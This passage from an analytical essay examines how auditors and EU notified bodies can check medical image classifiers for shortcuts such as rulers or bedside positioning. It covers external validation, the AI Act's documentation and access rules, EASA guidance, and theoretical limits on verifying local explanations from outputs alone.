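An auditor could skip all these methods and test the classifier on new patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that medicine should rely on thorough validation of this kind rather than on explanations. The case for this is strong because patients need the classifier to be right about people like them, and a large test at the hospital that will use it measures that. The test gives error rates that an auditor can compare with a requirement, and it requires only the classifier's outputs. If the classifier fails, the auditor can reject it without knowing why it failed.

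Explanations themselves need validating, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that they can add uncertainty instead of removing it. *To explain or not to explain* (2022), which discusses systems that support doctors' decisions, cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

The pneumonia study largely supports this view. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital showed, without a heat map, that 0.931 was misleading. Measuring accuracy by group likewise revealed the planted shortcut in the OSCAR experiments.

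External images may share the shortcut found in the training images. DeGrave and colleagues found that in external images, too, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Differences in patients' positions also carried over from one collection to the other. A COVID-19 classifier could use any of these and still do well in an external test.

For example, suppose 80% of COVID-19 patients at two hospitals are too ill to stand and have their X-rays taken in bed, compared with 20% of other patients. A classifier that detects only whether an X-ray was taken in bed is right for 80% of patients at both hospitals, so the external test shows no drop in accuracy. Yet the classifier misses every COVID-19 patient who can stand, and it gives the doctor no information beyond how the X-ray was taken, which the doctor already knows.

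Reporting results separately for bedside and standing X-rays would expose a classifier's reliance on that difference, but someone has to think of doing so first. The auditor can also check the external images for a suspected shortcut before using them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) did this with networks trained to detect differences in sharpness or contrast. The networks could tell positive from negative images in one public COVID-19 collection but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

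A drop in performance doesn't reveal its cause. The pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, although the fall in its AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 could suggest that it had broken down in Indiana. The misleading figure was the 0.931. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

The drop in the COVID-19 study could have had several causes. The researchers tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but neither closed the gap. The edits then showed that the markers and the patients' positions affected the output. A developer needs to know this to choose a repair, but an auditor could reject the classifiers on the external results alone.

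These cases support basing the verdict on validation, provided that the auditor reports results for the right groups of patients. Explanations can help the auditor choose those groups. After seeing the COVID-19 heat maps, an auditor would know to compare X-rays that have different markers or were taken from different directions, and could then report an error rate for each group.

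## What an assessor can demand and verify under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company has built software that labels photographs of moles as benign or suspicious and wants to sell it in the European Union. In the training images, most melanomas have a ruler beside them and most harmless moles don't. Without the company knowing, the network has learned to rely on the ruler. An outside organisation has to assess the software before it goes on sale, and the EU's AI Act will govern part of that assessment.

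### Which duties apply, and from when

The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. A medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a notified body to assess it (Legal 500, *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare*, 2026). A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products, and the manufacturer chooses its own. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, the MDR currently puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes need a notified body's certificate, so the mole classifier is high-risk.

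The high-risk duties for such products were due to start in August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 August 2028. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, the new date is 2 December 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

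Classifiers already on the market have longer to comply. If a company lawfully sells one copy before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. The amending law doesn't say whether retraining counts as such a change. If it does, a company that retrains its network to ignore rulers would have to meet the full requirements, which would give it a reason not to retrain. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

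The requirements may still change. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit for products whose own laws already give equal protection. It may limit duties such as technical documentation and information for users, but not the notified body's rights of access. A separate proposal from December 2025, not yet law, would go further. The European Parliament (2025) summarises it as a way to reduce burdens on manufacturers. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that it would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission adopts a further act to impose them. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's public health committee has since backed removing the duplicate requirements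 and having the Commission write rules for AI devices.

### What the company must document

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, and Article 13 covers the information for deployers, here the hospitals and doctors who use the software. The Omnibus left both unchanged. The table summarises the parts that come closest to an explanation.

| Provision | What the company must supply | Would it reveal the ruler? |
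|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, design | The general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters | Probably not |
| Annex IV, data | Where the training data came from, their main characteristics, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them | Only if someone recorded which images had rulers |
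| Annex IV, testing | Test procedures and data, measures of accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports | Only if a test compared images with and without rulers |
| Annex IV, limitations | Accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Probably not, because photographs with rulers are not a group of people |
| Article 13 | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, how to interpret the output and what the system can provide to help explain it | Only if the company already knew |

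None of these provisions expressly requires the company to find out or explain what its classifier has learned. The closest is the requirement to describe the system's "general logic", but the company could truthfully describe this as a convolutional network trained to minimise classification error on 10,000 labelled photographs. That tells the notified body how the developers built the classifier, but not whether it responds to rulers. The "relevance of the different parameters" is ambiguous. If "parameters" means the network's weights, there are millions of them, too many to describe usefully one by one. A notified body could reasonably argue that the logic of a trained classifier includes the features it responds to, but the text doesn't require a company to accept that reading.

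Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for doctors to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A probability, with instructions on what it means and when it is unreliable, might satisfy that. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions (Article 86), but only for systems that are high-risk because of their use, so it doesn't cover the mole classifier.

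*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly describes explainability as a key principle of the Act but notes, citing an earlier legal analysis, that the Act prescribes no rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. The paper also distinguishes explainability from auditability, a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment. The Act's documentation rules mostly serve auditability, which a company can achieve by keeping records, logs and data that an outsider can examine, even if nobody can explain the system's outputs.

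### What the notified body can request

The European Commission's *Annex VII*, the online text of the Act's procedure for outside assessment, gives notified bodies access in stages. The MDR still governs the overall procedure for a medical device, but the amended Act applies these powers to medical devices as well:

1. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its task requires.
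2. It can require the company to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
3. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It can get the trained model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

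For the mole classifier, the first three stages could be enough. Suppose an assessor looks through the training images and finds rulers in 700 of 1,000 melanoma photographs and 900 of 9,000 harmless ones. The assessor can then tell the company to add a ruler to 500 photographs of harmless moles and count how many the classifier relabels as "suspicious". If it relabels 150, the assessor has shown, without needing the weights, that the classifier relies heavily on the ruler.

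This works only if the assessor notices the rulers. The company's test images may also contain the same shortcut as its training images. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, expects its members to need independent data for additional testing in some cases (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

Under Annex VII, a company whose system fails the requirement on training data must also retrain it before applying again. The notified body must state in its refusal specifically what was wrong with the data, so a developer whose classifier used rulers as a shortcut would learn that the rulers were the problem.

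The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical limit on how large an effect can be. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but they are late, which the European Parliament and Council gave as one reason for postponing the duties. Until the standards exist, a notified body that finds 150 changed labels in 500 has to decide for itself whether to refuse a certificate. A refusal would be much harder to defend if only 15 labels had changed.

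Small and mid-sized companies may submit their documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. An assessor could therefore start with less detail, but can still demand further evidence.

### Aviation asks who needs the explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more explicit about explanations. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, distinguishes two kinds of explainability. One is for people who work on a system before or after its use, such as developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The other is for the people who use it, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

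An applicant for certification should list the groups other than users who need explanations, say what each group needs, and document the methods that meet those needs. For users, the applicant should decide what an explanation has to contain, when it should appear, and how much detail suits the task and the person's expertise, since a pilot with four seconds to react can't study a heat map. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for.

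If the mole classifier had to follow this guidance, its company would have to write down what its developers and its assessor each need to know about learned features, a step the Act does not include. They might still miss the ruler, but a blank entry would be easy to notice.

EASA's paper is guidance, and applicants may propose other ways to show that a system is safe. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

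### Can the notified body rely on the company's explanations?

The company might offer as evidence a heat map for each photograph in a test set, all highlighting the mole. Supplied explanations can be misleading, so the notified body needs a way to check them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove how much data an auditor needs to do this when they see only a classifier's outputs and the accompanying explanations.

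An explanation of one input x can be treated as a region Rₓ around x paired with a simple rule gₓ that should agree with the classifier f inside that region. For example, an explanation might state that the classifier labels every photograph "suspicious" if the lesion is at least as dark and as wide as this one. A gradient heat map also fits this form, though less obviously. Its rule is the linear approximation to the classifier defined by the gradient, and its region is a small ball around the image where that approximation is supposed to hold.

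The error of one explanation, its local loss, is the share of inputs in the region for which rule and classifier disagree:

L(x) = P( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in Rₓ )

The auditor chooses the largest acceptable error, γ. The quantity to estimate is the share of all inputs whose explanations reach or exceed it:

L_γ = P( L(x) ≥ γ )

With γ = 0.1, an L_γ of 0.03 means that 3% of inputs have explanations that are wrong for at least a tenth of their region.

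The auditor receives n randomly drawn inputs, the classifier's output for each, and an explanation for each. To test one explanation, the auditor looks for other inputs from the sample that fall inside its region and counts the disagreements. This is why the size of the regions matters. The locality λ is the probability that a random input falls in a region, taken for the smallest region that the explanation method produces:

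λ = minimum over x of P( x′ in Rₓ )

Suppose the notified body has 10,000 photographs, and the region of the explanation above covers 1% of such images, so about 100 of the photographs fall inside it. If the classifier labels 20 of those "benign", the explanation's error is about 20%, and the auditor can reject it. But if the region covers one image in a million, the expected number of photographs inside it is 0.01. There is then a 99% chance that the auditor finds none and cannot test the explanation.

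Pooling evidence from many explanations can't always make up for having few images per region. Suppose the auditor finds exactly one other photograph in each of 10,000 regions, and the classifier contradicts the rule in 1,000 of them. Every explanation might be wrong for 10% of its region, or 9,000 explanations might be perfect and the other 1,000 wrong everywhere in their regions. With γ = 0.2, L_γ is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but the auditor's data look the same in both. Two photographs per region would be enough to tell these cases apart. The proof uses harder cases, which an auditor can't tell apart without many more images in the same region.

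### How many images are enough

The results allow two tolerances. The auditor's estimate may be off by ε₂, and the threshold γ may be off by a proportion ε₁. Writing ε for the larger tolerance, the lower bound says that for any auditing procedure there is a classifier and an explanation method for which the estimate will be outside the tolerances at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

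Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, the required number of inputs grows roughly as 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller need nearly a thousand times as many images. The proof includes a version with explicit constants, in which n images are too few if n ≤ 1/(2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε)). With both tolerances at 0.01 and a λ of one in a trillion, 42 million images are not enough. The bound is loose, since for a λ of one in a million it rules out only samples of up to 127 images.

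Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing procedure that works for large enough samples. It divides the inputs into two sets and uses the second to check the explanations of the first. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

For regions that each cover at least 1% of images, with γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, this takes about 250,000 images, which is a lot for a medical audit but not absurd. For regions that each cover one in a million images, it takes 2.5 billion.

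### Why images are especially difficult

The regions tend to shrink as the number of dimensions d, the number of values that describe an input, grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with three nested spheres that are very close together. The classifier outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball around the point and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat cut. A large ball includes curved pieces of all three spheres, which no flat cut separates well, and a small ball contains almost no data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all inputs.

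| Dimensions | Largest share of inputs in the ball | Sample needed to expect 100 of them there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 | 900 |
| 11 | 1 in 59,049 | 5.9 million |
| 31 | 1 in 206 trillion | 21 quadrillion |

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The effective number of dimensions in real photographs is much smaller, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and most moles look roughly alike. Even a small number is enough to defeat the auditor, as the row for 31 dimensions shows.

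The argument is less rigorous for real images, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg didn't measure how local heat maps are on an image classifier. They point out that a SmoothGrad map is so specific to its photograph that nobody would expect the linear rule behind it to work on other natural images. That seems right, since a map that marks a mole in the centre is of little use for a photograph with the mole in a corner. Their definitions also leave out some popular methods, including those that use Shapley values (a way of dividing an output among the inputs), because these don't define a region.

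The lower bound is a worst case, so a particular company's explanations might be easier to check, but the notified body could know this only by trusting the company. Passing the test would not be enough either, because an explanation can match the classifier throughout its region and still mislead its reader.

### Choosing the images instead of waiting for them

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking such explanations requires an auditor with more access to the model. Their auditor receives random inputs, but a notified body that runs its own tests can choose them. It can take one photograph and make 300 variations of it within the stated region, so it can test the explanation even if natural photographs rarely fall there. If the classifier agrees with the explanation on all 300, the error rate for variations of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence.

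This check measures something slightly different from the local loss, which concerns images that occur in practice, because edited images may not resemble those. The assessor also needs the company to specify the region, which heat maps usually don't do. A notified body that accepts heat maps at all should ask for them to be stated as testable predictions, such as "The output stays within 0.05 if you replace everything outside the mole with plain skin," rather than as "The classifier looked at the mole," which doesn't predict anything. An assessor can test the first claim on 300 photographs in an afternoon.

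Cen and Alur give another reason to start with outputs. A change in output after an edit is definitely a property of the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The same test works on the next version of the product, even if the company has replaced the whole network. But output tests can't show whether the developers followed good practice.

The kind of access therefore determines which explanations a notified body can check.

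| Access | Explanations it makes checkable | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for random images, with the company's explanations | Rules that cover a large share of images | Heat maps and other explanations of single photographs |
| Outputs for images that the assessor chooses or edits | Statements about the effect of a change, such as "adding a ruler raises the score by 0.2" | Internal features, and shortcuts that nobody thinks to test |
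| Training data | Statements about where a shortcut came from and how common it was | Whether the classifier uses it |
| Weights | Gradient heat maps, concept vectors, neurons and circuits, which the assessor can recompute | Whether the names people give to internal features are right |
| Weights and training data | Statements about what training on different images would change, and comparisons with control and null classifiers | Shortcuts that also affect the assessor's own test images |

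The weights are the hardest of these to get, because the notified body must first show that everything else was insufficient. If the company relies on heat maps and won't turn them into predictions about edited images, the notified body could cite the theorem to argue that no realistic number of outputs would verify the heat maps. With the weights, it can compute the heat maps itself and run the deletion and randomisation tests on them. It should also run a few hundred photographs through both the supplied model and the product on sale to check that they are the same classifier.
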